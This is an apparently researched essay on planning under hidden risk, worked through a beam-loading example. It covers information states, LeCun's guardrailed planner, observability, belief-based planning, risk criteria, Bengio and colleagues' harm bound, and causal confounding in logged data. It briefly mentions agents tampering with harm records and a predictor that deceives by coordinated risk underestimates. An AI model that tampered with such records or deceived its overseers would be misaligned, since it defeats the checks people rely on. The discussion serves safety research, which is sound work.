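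Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, put the reward into the definition. They call a compressed history $z_t$ an information state if, for every history and action,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t], \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward. They prove that a planner working from $z_t$ can do as well as one that remembers everything. At the last step only the immediate reward matters, so the first condition makes the two planners' values equal. The second condition then carries that equality back one step at a time to the start. They point out that predictive state representations predict observations "but not necessarily rewards", so a cost that the agent does not observe needs a forecast of its own.

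One of their examples is a machine whose wear is hidden from its operator. At each moment the operator can run the machine or pay to stop and inspect it, and after an inspection can repair or replace it. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then form an information state, so they are enough to choose the best maintenance schedule without estimating the current wear directly.

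### When the forecasts are slightly wrong

No learned model meets these conditions exactly, so Subramanian and colleagues also derive an error bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the predicted reward and $\delta$ the largest error in the predicted distribution of the next code. Over $T$ steps, the planner's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$2\big(T\epsilon + (T-1)\rho\,\delta\big),$$

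where $\rho$ measures how sharply the estimated value can change with the next code. An accurate enough model therefore gives a nearly optimal plan, which is a real point in favour of this view.

But being "accurate enough" can require very small errors in probability when accidents are rare and severe. Suppose the builder's model puts the chance of collapse at 0.4% instead of 2%. The predicted value of a heavy load is then $0.996 \times 100 - 0.004 \times 10{,}000 = 59.6$, which is higher than the 50 for a light load. This error of 1.6 percentage points makes the planner choose heavy loads, which leaves it 152 worse off per beam on average. The bound allows this, because $\epsilon$ is about 162 and the guarantee is only that the loss stays below about 323.

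The bound also requires the errors to be small for every history and every action, but training only makes them small on average over the record. If heavy loads are rare in the record, an error like this one hardly affects the average. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for planners that prepare for the worst outcome instead of the average one. Its learning experiment uses a toy problem with simple dynamics.

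### LeCun's planner

The best-known proposal to build a planner on such predictions comes from Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who founded the start-up AMI Labs. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the planner proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts encoded versions of the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those predictions. The planner then adjusts the actions to lower the cost. The designers fix some of the cost terms so that training cannot change them, while a trained critic estimates costs further ahead. In later talks, LeCun has called the fixed safety terms guardrails because the planner has to satisfy them whatever its task is.

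Since the current code does not determine everything that happens next, the predictor takes an additional input:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t, w_t).$$

LeCun calls $w_t$ a latent variable. It represents whatever the model cannot predict from the code and the action, so different values of $w_t$ give different possible futures. For a new beam, $w_t$ could represent whether the beam has a crack. If the model has learned the right frequencies, a heavy load leads to a collapse in 2% of sampled futures, and a guardrail that penalizes collapses can detect this risk.

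The planner needs to sample more than ten futures for a heavy load, because ten have an 82% chance of including no collapse. And if the training data contain no collapses, no value of $w_t$ will make the model predict one, so the guardrail has nothing to penalize.

This is also in some tension with the usual argument for JEPA models. According to IBM's *Beyond language*, LeCun told MIT Technology Review that a generative model will fail if it tries to predict every detail of the future. JEPA models are meant to leave out unpredictable details. A crack is also unpredictable from a photograph, so a JEPA model might leave out the possibility of one, and a fixed guardrail does not guarantee that the model will keep it.

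Existing systems implement only part of the proposal. V-JEPA 2's planner, for example, has no guardrail cost and does not sample a latent variable.

### When a learned code matches the world

A guardrail that uses codes works only if it can extract the relevant facts from them. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove what they describe as the first identifiability result for JEPA models. Such a result guarantees that training recovers the world's real variables up to some simple ambiguity. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar codes to two related views of a scene and keeps the overall distribution of codes Gaussian, or bell-shaped.

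They assume that the world has independent Gaussian variables, each with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two views. The encoder that minimizes the training loss then recovers those variables exactly, up to a rotation or reflection, because distortion makes the two views' codes less alike. With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear function of a variable has a correlation of 0.9 between views, a purely quadratic one 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Training for similar codes therefore favours the linear function. They also prove that, within a broad class of worlds, the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. In simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered up to 1,024 variables almost perfectly.

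The theorem gives reason to trust the encoder, but it doesn't apply to beams whose cracks are hidden. To recover the variables, the encoder has to undo the process that turned them into images, and that is impossible if a cracked and an intact beam give the same image. The theorem also involves no actions, since its training pairs are just two views of a scene, so we can't use it to tell whether the model has learned what a heavy load does.

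Klindt and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that a plan made in the recovered code is as good as one made with the true variables. The theorem takes the true effects of actions as given and translates them into the code. It also covers only objectives that stay the same when the variables are rotated, such as a penalty on their overall size. This excludes a limit on one particular variable, but labelled examples could show the designer which direction in the code corresponds to that variable, so this restriction seems less serious than taking the effects of actions as given.

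### What the record has to contain

The sufficiency proof assumes the right probability for every sequence of actions, but a learned model has evidence only about the sequences someone tried. To learn about a danger, the model needs a record of someone taking the triggering action in the states where it is dangerous, often enough for the danger to occur. If the builder put heavy loads on 50 random beams, there would be a 36% chance that none collapsed, leaving the model no collapse to learn from. The record also has to show what the actions did, and it can mislead if an unrecorded cause of the outcome also influenced the choice of action.

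The model also needs enough memory, and in the float and reset example, no fixed number of recent steps is sufficient. A model that uses only the last two steps has to give the same forecast after 3 floats as after 30, although the chance that a reset shows 1 is 0.375 after 3 and about 0.2 after 30. A model that updates a compact state at every step can avoid this problem without storing the whole history.

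The remaining condition is that the harm appears in the observations. Unlike with the other conditions, no amount of data or memory can make up for failing this one.

### A danger that no action reveals

Consider a machine with two internal variables. Its only sensor shows $x_1$, which responds to the operator's input $u$. The other variable, $x_2$, grows by 10% a step and must stay below 1:

$$x_{1,t+1} = 0.9\,x_{1,t} + u_t, \qquad x_{2,t+1} = 1.1\,x_{2,t}, \qquad y_t = x_{1,t}.$$

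If $x_2$ starts at 0, it stays there. If it starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.97 at step 48 and 1.07 at step 49, so it passes the limit. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, whatever the operator does, so the two starting states are predictively equivalent even though only the first is safe. A perfect model of the readings under every action would give no warning that $x_2$ will pass the limit.

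This does not contradict the sufficiency proof, which covers only costs computed from observations. A defender could add that real harms usually become visible eventually. If the machine catches fire when $x_2$ passes 1, and a camera records the fire, the two states are no longer predictively equivalent. But their forecasts differ only from step 49 on, so a planner that predicts only 20 steps ahead would still miss the danger at the start.

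Control engineers call a system observable if its inputs and outputs over some period determine the state it started in. A linear system with $n$ variables, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ and $y_t = Cx_t$, is observable if and only if the matrices $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$, stacked on top of each other, have rank $n$. In the example, $C = (1 \;\; 0)$ and $CA = (0.9 \;\; 0)$. The second column is zero, so the rank is 1 instead of 2 and the system is not observable.

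Detectability is a weaker requirement that allows part of the state to stay hidden, as long as that part decays on its own. If $x_2$ shrank by 10% a step instead of growing, the system would be detectable, and any error in an estimate of $x_2$ would fade. But the system could still be unsafe while $x_2$ shrank. If $x_2$ started at 5, it would stay above the limit of 1 until step 16, and the sensor would not show it.

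It may seem that a more imaginative choice of inputs would expose $x_2$. In a linear system it cannot. The output at step $t$ is

$$y_t = CA^t x_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} CA^{t-1-j}Bu_j.$$

If two starting states $x_0$ and $x_0'$ receive the same inputs, the sum on the right is the same for both. Subtracting one output from the other cancels that sum and leaves $CA^t(x_0 - x_0')$, which doesn't depend on the inputs. So if the engineer already knows the matrices, experimenting reveals no more about the starting state than watching does, although learning $B$ may still require varied inputs.

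In a nonlinear system, the input can interact with the hidden variable. Suppose the sensor variable instead follows

$$x_{1,t+1} = 0.9\,x_{1,t} + u_t\,x_{2,t}.$$

When the input is zero, the readings don't depend on $x_2$. When $x_2$ is 0.01, an input of 1 shifts the next reading by 0.01, and an input of 10 shifts it by 0.1. With a nonzero input, a sensitive enough sensor would reveal $x_2$ long before it reached the limit. The beams are also nonlinear, since the effect of the load depends on the crack, but they have a threshold. A light load doesn't reveal the crack, and a load heavy enough to reveal it also makes the beam collapse.

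## The case for planning over every hidden possibility

A builder who can't find the cracks in a beam without breaking it can still choose sensible loads. Similarly, on the third view, the planner assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and picks the action with the best expected outcome under these probabilities, which together are called its belief.

### How a belief changes

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought this approach from operations research into artificial intelligence. Their agent, as Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe it, has two parts. A state estimator updates the belief after each step, and a policy chooses an action from the belief. If the agent holds the belief $b_t$, takes action $a_t$ and then observes $o_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

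$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{P(o_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t)}.$$

The sum applies the known effects of the action to the old belief. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their small example is a row of four squares. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot is equally likely to start on any of those three, and it tries to move east. It goes east 90% of the time and west the other 10%, and stays put if a wall is in the way. If it doesn't see the goal afterwards, the probabilities it assigns to the first, second and fourth squares become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the robot can infer that it is probably in the fourth square.

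The belief is all that the agent needs to remember. Once we know the probabilities of the current states, the rest of the history says nothing more about what will happen under any plan. Two histories with the same belief therefore have the same best plan and the same expected payoff, which for a single action is

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this reward looks strange, because the agent seems to earn it merely by believing that it is in a good state. The reward works because they assume a "complete and correct model", under which the agent's belief matches the true frequency of each state.

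A belief can also include a danger that never affects the sensors. Suppose the machine's hidden variable $x_2$, which grows by 10% a step, starts at 0.01 in 1% of machines and at 0 in the rest. Both kinds of machine give the same readings, so the probability that $x_2$ started at 0.01 stays at 1% however long the operator watches. But the belief update also applies the growth to $x_2$, so by step 48 the belief gives a 1% chance that $x_2$ has reached 0.97. The planner can then switch the machine off before $x_2$ reaches the limit.

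### What a test is worth

Let $p$ be the chance that a beam is cracked. A light load is worth 50 whatever $p$ is, and a heavy load is worth

$$100(1-p) - 10{,}000\,p = 100 - 10{,}100\,p.$$

At $p = 0.02$ this gives the earlier figure of −102. The heavy load is better only if $p$ is below $50/10{,}100$, or about 0.5%.

Now suppose the builder can buy a scan for 10 that finds 90% of cracks and never raises a false alarm. An alarm means that the beam is certainly cracked. If the result is clear, the beam's chance of being cracked falls to

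$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.1}{0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.98} \approx 0.2\%.$$

That is below 0.5%, so the best plan is to put a heavy load on beams that pass and a light load on beams that fail. Of every 1,000 beams, 980 are intact and carry heavy loads, 18 fail the scan and carry light loads, and 2 are cracked but pass and then collapse. The average payoff is

$$0.98 \times 100 + 0.018 \times 50 - 0.002 \times 10{,}000 - 10 = 68.9.$$

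The scan raises the payoff by 18.9 after subtracting its price of 10, so the builder should buy it at any price up to 28.9. Even a perfect scan would be worth no more than 49, the amount by which the missing sensor reduced the payoff earlier.

If the scan finds a fraction $d$ of the cracks, the plan is worth $201d - 112$, which exceeds the light load's 50 only if $d$ is above about 81%. Below about 76%, the scan is worthless even if it is free, because no result would change the builder's decision. Even after a clear result, the chance of a crack would be more than 0.5%, so the builder would still use the light load.

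Kaelbling and colleagues point out that their framework does not distinguish between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. In their example, a robot learns it is in a dead end by crashing. Placing a heavy load on a beam also shows whether the beam is intact, and an agent may choose it partly for that reason. Suppose each beam has to carry five loads in turn and a collapsed beam earns nothing more. Without a scan, five light loads are worth 250. Using heavy loads from the start is worth $0.98 \times 500 - 200 = 290$, because a beam that holds the first one is certainly intact. A planner that maximises the expected payoff would therefore load untested beams heavily and accept 20 collapses per 1,000 beams. If the penalty of 10,000 for a collapse leaves out part of the harm, such as injuries, this plan is a serious mistake. The scan would avoid most of these collapses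 and raise the value to 464.5.

### Why the likeliest state is not enough

Kaelbling and colleagues reject planning for only the most probable state as a general method, even though it would be simpler, because the agent has to account for its uncertainty. A new beam is most likely intact, and a heavy load is best for an intact beam. A planner that treats the beam as certainly intact loses 102 per beam on average, although it is right about the state 98% of the time.

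Such a planner also has no reason to buy the scan. If the beam is certainly intact, the scan can only come back clear, so spending 10 on it gains nothing. The same is true of any planner whose world model returns only one forecast.

### Average, limit or worst case

A belief gives the probabilities, but the designer must still decide how much risk to accept. Maximising the expected payoff treats a 0.2% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 20. Some designers prefer to limit the probability of failure. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) formulates this as finding controls that succeed with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted failure rate.

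Suppose such a limit replaces the penalty for a collapse in the planner's score. Loading every beam heavily then scores 98, the scan plan 88.9 and the light load 50. If the planner has to use one plan for all beams, it chooses heavy loads under a 5% limit, the scan plan under a 1% limit and light loads under a 0.1% limit.

The meaning of a probability limit also depends on what the probability is averaged over. The conformal paper averages over planning problems drawn from some distribution. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a builder could satisfy such a guarantee by loading all beams heavily, even though every cracked one would collapse. Accidents can also be likely overall when the limit per beam is small. At 0.2% per beam, the chance of at least one collapse among 1,000 beams is about 86%.

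A worst-case planner considers only the worst outcome that the belief allows. For the beams, it chooses the light load, which always earns 50. It would not buy even a perfect scan, because in the worst case the beam is cracked, and the builder still uses the light load but earns 10 less. This rule is therefore safe here, but it assigns no value to finding out whether a beam is cracked.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, so it lies between the average and the worst case. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it to planning with beliefs. Applied to the total payoff per beam with a fraction of 5%, CVaR gives the scan plan a value of about −332, so it also favours the light load. The scan plan scores higher only if the fraction is at least 53%.

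With the scan on offer, the rules lead to these choices:

| Rule | Choice for a new beam | Average payoff | Expected collapses per 1,000 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest state | Heavy load, no scan | −102 | 20 |
| Highest expected payoff | Scan, heavy load if clear | 68.9 | 2 |
| Collapse limit of 5% | Heavy load, no scan | −102 | 20 |
| Collapse limit of 1% | Scan, heavy load if clear | 68.9 | 2 |
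| Collapse limit of 0.1% | Light load, no scan | 50 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Light load, no scan | 50 | 0 |
| Worst case | Light load, no scan | 50 | 0 |

### Bounding harm when the odds are unknown

All of this assumes the builder knows that 2% of beams are cracked. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that does not know which theory of the world is right and wants an upper bound on the chance that an action causes harm. They compare the problem to a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates can give a low chance of harm even when the member who is right predicts harm. Taking the highest estimate is safe, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much weight as a plausible one.

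Their solution is to take the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible. They rank the theories by their probability given the data. A theory stays on the list if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $I^\alpha$ is that list and $\tau^*$ is the true theory, then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau_i)$$

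at every moment, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability. This holds because the true theory is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial probability to data that it generated.

Suppose the builder considers three theories, in which 0%, 2% or 20% of beams are cracked, with prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging over the theories gives a 2.6% chance of collapse under a heavy load. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the 20% theory drops off the list and the bound is 2%. But if the 2% theory is true, a guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires $\alpha$ below $0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.015$. At that level, the 20% theory stays on the list and the bound is 20%.

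A million light loads would not change these numbers, because all three theories predict that every beam will stand under a light load. Fifty heavy loads with one collapse would rule out the 0% theory and reduce the probability of the 20% theory to about 0.02%, which lowers the bound to 2%.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution, where the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives a valid bound once there is enough data. This result assumes that the theories all predict different observations, which is not true for a record of light loads. The version with the list does not need this assumption, so it is the relevant one for hidden dangers.

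They discuss a similar case. Under one theory, the harm signal appears when harm occurs, and under another, it appears when someone records harm. As long as the recording works, no data can shift the odds between the two. With a small enough $\alpha$, both are likely to stay on the list, so the agent can treat tampering with the records as dangerous before it has ever happened.

In their experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose payoffs depended on a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones. A payoff above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each safety filter. With $\alpha$ near 0, the filter based on the bound blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like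 a filter that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound has the advantage of a guarantee, but this experiment doesn't show that it gives a better trade-off between safety and reward in practice than the average.

A limit on the risk of each action can also leave the risk over a whole episode high. Even a filter that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions at that level of risk would cause an explosion in about 93% of episodes.

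*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this idea part of a larger proposal for Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and risky actions would not go ahead. Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing it with 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

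Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later gave a formal safety argument for the predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training loss and the factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk and nothing in the training rewards that coordination.

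The argument is about deception, though, and a single honest underestimate is enough to make a beam with a hidden crack collapse. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and they say that whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards is a separate question. The 2026 theorem therefore makes no progress on the beam problem beyond the 2024 bound.

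### Planning over several sampled futures

A network that works from camera images has no list of hidden states to assign probabilities to, but it can sample possible futures. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA-style model that generates different futures from the same recent frames and planned actions. Their motivating example is a robot looking for a fridge outside its view. A model that makes a single forecast puts the fridge where it usually stood in training, while theirs can put it in different places in different samples.

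For each candidate action sequence $a$ the planner draws ten futures and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \lVert \hat z^{(i)} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 - \beta\, U(a),$$

where $\hat z^{(i)}$ is the final code in sample $i$ and $U$ is the variance among the samples. The second term is a bonus for actions with uncertain results, which encourages the robot to go and look at places it has not seen.

In a large simulated maze with a limited view, two versions of the new model reached the goal in 84% and 86% of trials, compared with 64.5% for LeWorldModel, which makes a single forecast. Giving LeWorldModel 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success rate to only 74%. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot, the new model did about as well as the older ones, at 28% to 30%.

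Each method was tested in 60 episodes in a simulated kitchen. LeWorldModel reached the goal in 45% of them, while the sampling model reached it in 71.7% without the bonus and 80% with it. A version that generates its samples differently reached 90%. When less than half of the goal was visible at the start, the bonus raised the number of successes from one to five out of six episodes. When the goal was almost fully visible, the bonus lowered it from 21 to 19 out of 22.

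These numbers support the method, but they are weaker evidence about hidden state than they seem. Feng and colleagues sorted 39 episodes by how much of the goal was visible, and without the bonus the sampling model succeeded in 16 more of them than LeWorldModel. In 11 of those 16, the goal was almost fully visible from the start, so most of that gain did not come from dealing with a hidden goal.

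The experiments also measure whether the robot arrives, not whether it avoids accidents. The bonus is the wrong incentive for avoiding accidents because it cancels some or all of the penalty that the squared distances put on plans with spread-out outcomes. That makes sense when the uncertain action is turning a camera, but with an untested beam, the uncertain action is putting the heavy load on it. Ten samples will also usually miss a 2% chance of collapse, as with LeCun's planner.

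### The cost of computing beliefs

Exact planning with beliefs quickly becomes impractical. A plan has to say what to do after every possible observation, so it is a tree. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 two-step plans, 128 three-step plans, 32,768 four-step plans and over two billion five-step plans. Kaelbling and colleagues discard plans that are never the best for any belief, which helps a lot in practice, but some problems remain exponentially hard for their algorithm.

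The belief can also become too large. Twenty beams have about a million combinations of cracked and intact. If the beams crack independently, the builder needs only one probability for each beam. This shortcut fails if the beams come in bad batches, because finding one cracked beam is then evidence about the others. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller noted in 1999 that full beliefs are intractable for large problems, though an approximate belief can often stay fairly close to the true one.

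Approximation works well when its errors are spread evenly. In the beam example, the decision changes at a 0.5% chance of a crack, so an approximation that drops unlikely states to save memory would drop the cracked state, the only one that matters to the decision. A designer could instead choose which states to keep by multiplying each state's probability by the harm it could cause. By that measure, the cracked beam counts for 200 under a heavy load and the intact beam counts for zero.

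### How much caution is too much

A planner that accounts for every possibility may do nothing useful. Some theory that fits the record of light loads will predict that the next light load collapses the beam, and a filter that includes this theory might block light loads too. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems in their 2024 paper. They can bound how often the filter underestimates harm, but not how much it overestimates harm.

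One remedy is to let the agent ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that plans for the worst case over an adjustable number of world models. Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. If the agent considers enough models and can represent the true world, it is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

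This seems a reasonable answer to paralysis, because the agent can learn from the mentor's actions which fears are groundless. If the mentor only places light loads, the agent would learn that light loads are safe but stay as unsure as before about heavy ones. The builder would then earn 50 per beam, which is less than it would earn with the scan plan but better than a collapse.

### A danger missing from the list

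The most serious objection is that the belief covers only hazards the model includes. The crack is a known unknown. The builder doesn't know which beams have one, but knows that cracks exist, how common they are and what they do. An unknown unknown is a hazard missing from the model. Its prior probability is zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so no evidence can raise it.

Suppose that 1% of beams also have a corroded core, which the scan can't detect and which makes them collapse under a heavy load. A builder who has never heard of corrosion still values the scan plan at 68.9. But roughly 12 beams in 1,000 now collapse instead of 2, so the plan's true value is about −30, which is worse than using light loads.

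The harm bound has the same weakness, since it requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the true theory is missing, the simpler result can be adapted to show that the probability settles on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and a theory in which there are no cracks fits a record of light loads perfectly.

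A defender can reply by assigning some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something else is wrong with this beam". This is sensible, and engineers do something similar with safety margins, but the probability is hard to choose. After a clear scan the chance of a crack is 0.2%, and a heavy load stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 0.5%. So every beam that passes the scan will carry a heavy load if the builder gives the catch-all less than about 0.3%, and no beam will if the builder gives it more.

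Evidence could settle the number, but collecting it would mean taking the risk that the catch-all is meant to prevent. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one collapse from a defect that affects 0.3% of beams, the builder would have to put heavy loads on about 1,000 beams that had passed the scan.

The figures for the known hazard also have to come from outside knowledge. If the scan finds only 70% of cracks but the builder believes the advertised 90%, the plan is worth 28.7 instead of 68.9, again less than the light load is worth.

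## Can logged data show what an action would do?

The builder might look for such figures in the site's records. Suppose operators have loaded these beams for years and logged every load and whether the beam stood. Cracked and intact beams were passively equivalent in the earlier record of light loads. This log includes heavy loads on both kinds of beam, and some collapses, so a world model trained on it seems to have the evidence that the earlier record lacked.

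The trouble lies in how the operators chose. A cracked beam makes a faint noise when the crane lifts it, and they have learned to recognise it. They put heavy loads on 90% of intact beams and 5% of cracked ones, and nobody writes the noise down. Out of 1,000 beams:

| Load | Intact | Cracked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 882, all stand | 1, collapses | 883 |
| Light | 98, all stand | 19, all stand | 117 |

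In the log, 1 in 883 heavy loads (0.11%) ends in a collapse. At that rate, a heavy load has an expected value of about 89, so a planner that relies on the log will put heavy loads on every beam. But a heavy load on a randomly chosen beam causes a collapse 2% of the time, and its true expected value is −102.

### Seeing a load and choosing one

The crack is a confounder because it influences both the load and the outcome. An operator's choice of a heavy load is evidence that the beam is uncracked, but a planner's own choice of a heavy load is not, because the planner hasn't heard anything.

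Causal inference marks the difference with the do-operator. $P(y \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ in cases where action $a$ happened to occur. $P(y \mid do(a))$ is its probability when someone sets the action to $a$, whatever would normally have decided it. If $u$ is the unrecorded cause, then

$$P(y \mid a) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u)\,P(u \mid a), \qquad P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u)\,P(u).$$

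Both formulas use the same effect of the load on each kind of beam and differ only in how common each kind is. Cracked beams make up 0.11% of the beams that operators loaded heavily but 2% of the whole stock. *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sets out a similar pair of formulas for world models, with mass and friction as the hidden causes.

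A model trained in the ordinary way to predict outcomes from logged actions learns the first formula, because its error is lowest when it forecasts a 0.11% chance of collapse under a heavy load. Under the logarithmic score used earlier, a model that correctly put the risk of heavily loading a random beam at 2% would have nearly three times the error on the heavy-load records, so testing on held-out logs would favour the wrong model.

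More data of the same kind only narrows the planner's estimate around the wrong number. A million logged heavy loads would include about 1,130 collapses, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.106% to 0.120% for the collapse rate. A planner that estimated its uncertainty from the number of records would get a value near zero.

### Different worlds, one log

It may seem that a cleverer analysis could detect the operators' hearing from the log. It cannot, because quite different worlds produce exactly the same log:

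| How the operators choose | Cracked beams per 1,000 | Collapse rate if every beam got a heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| They use light loads only on beams they hear crack | 118 | 11.8% |
| They hear most cracks and are sometimes cautious with intact beams | 20 | 2% |
| They hear nothing and choose at random | about 1.1 | 0.11% |
| They hear cracks and always load those beams heavily | 1 | 0.1% |

In each of these worlds, operators put heavy loads on 883 of every 1,000 beams, and one collapses. The second row describes the true world, but the log fits all four equally well.

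The general result is the causal hierarchy theorem, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) named after the three layers of questions that Judea Pearl distinguished. The layers are seeing, doing and imagining: what we should expect given what we observe, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. In plain terms, the theorem is that for almost any system, there is another system that gives the same answers at one layer and different answers at a higher one.

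In *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), "almost any" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a causal model drawn at random would have no chance of being one. For inferring the effects of actions from observations, *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) makes the stronger claim that a second model of this kind always exists.

The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many more bits someone with infinite observational data would need to specify what actions would do. In a family of simple models with $n$ yes-or-no variables, this number grows in proportion to $n^2$.

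However, the theorem shows only that at least one question about what an action would do cannot be answered from the log. Others may be answerable. The theorem also applies only if we make no assumptions about how the data arose. The builder in earlier sections knew that 2% of beams are cracked and that a cracked beam always collapses under a heavy load, and those two facts are enough to pick out the second row of the table.

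### What the log does establish

Without any such knowledge, the log still rules out some answers. The econometrician Charles Manski and the statistician James Robins found the limits around 1990, and Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, writes them as

$$P(a, y) \;\le\; P(y \mid do(a)) \;\le\; P(a, y) + 1 - P(a).$$

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) shows where they come from. Split the beams into those that received a heavy load and those that did not. The log shows what happened to the first group. For the second, nobody knows what a heavy load would have done, so we first suppose that none of those beams would have collapsed and then that all of them would have. For the beams, $P(a,y) = 0.001$ and $P(a) = 0.883$, which gives

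$$0.001 \;\le\; P(\text{collapse} \mid do(\text{heavy})) \;\le\; 0.001 + 0.117 = 0.118.$$

The risk is between 0.1% and 11.8%, and the top and bottom rows of the table of worlds show that both ends are possible. A heavy load is therefore worth between −1,092 and 90. A light load is worth 50, so the bounds do not show which load is better on average, but they do show that 89 is close to the best case for a heavy load.

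The distance between the bounds is $1 - P(a)$, the share of cases in which the operators did something else. If they had used heavy loads on only a tenth of the beams, the bounds would be 90 percentage points apart. Plans with several steps have the same problem, because only records that contain the whole sequence of actions show the plan's outcome. If the operators followed the whole plan in half the records, the bounds are 50 points apart.

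Bounds like these can also show that a simulator is wrong, as in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023). A world model that forecast a 15% chance of collapse would contradict the log, whatever the operators had heard. A model that forecast 0.11% would pass the test, but passing gives little reason to trust a model.

Bellot derives tighter bounds from patterns of statistical independence among the recorded variables. His method assumes that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than coincidence. It doesn't tighten the builder's bounds, because the only recorded variables are the load and the outcome, and they depend on each other.

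### What closes the gap

Better answers require information from outside the log. Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that scale is not enough when there is confounding, and that a learner needs either expert knowledge or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions.

Randomising the action is the most direct remedy. If a coin decides the load, the noise cannot influence it, and the collapse rate under heavy loads will approach 2%. Trying this on 1,000 beams would cost about 20 collapses, but the existing log makes a smaller experiment possible. If $q$ is the share of beams given light loads that would have collapsed under heavy ones, then

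$$P(\text{collapse} \mid do(\text{heavy})) = 0.001 + 0.117\,q.$$

Only $q$ is unknown. To estimate it, the builder can let the operators choose as usual and then replace a few of their light loads, picked at random, with heavy ones. The true value of $q$ is 16%, so 20 such trials have a 97% chance of producing at least one collapse, compared with 33% for 20 trials on beams from the whole stock. Heavy loads are worth using on every beam only if $q$ is below about 3.4%, so even a small experiment could be informative. It would still cause about three collapses, because deliberately probing for faults means causing some failures.

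Recording what the operators knew avoids that drawback. Suppose a microphone had picked up noise from every cracked beam and none from the intact ones, and the log marked each beam as noisy or quiet. Among the heavily loaded beams, every noisy one collapsed and no quiet one did. Weighting these rates by how common each kind of beam is gives an overall collapse rate under heavy loads of $0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0 = 2\%$. This works only because the operators sometimes loaded a noisy beam heavily. A log of 1,000 beams would contain just one such case, and without it, the log couldn't be used to estimate how often noisy beams collapse under heavy loads.

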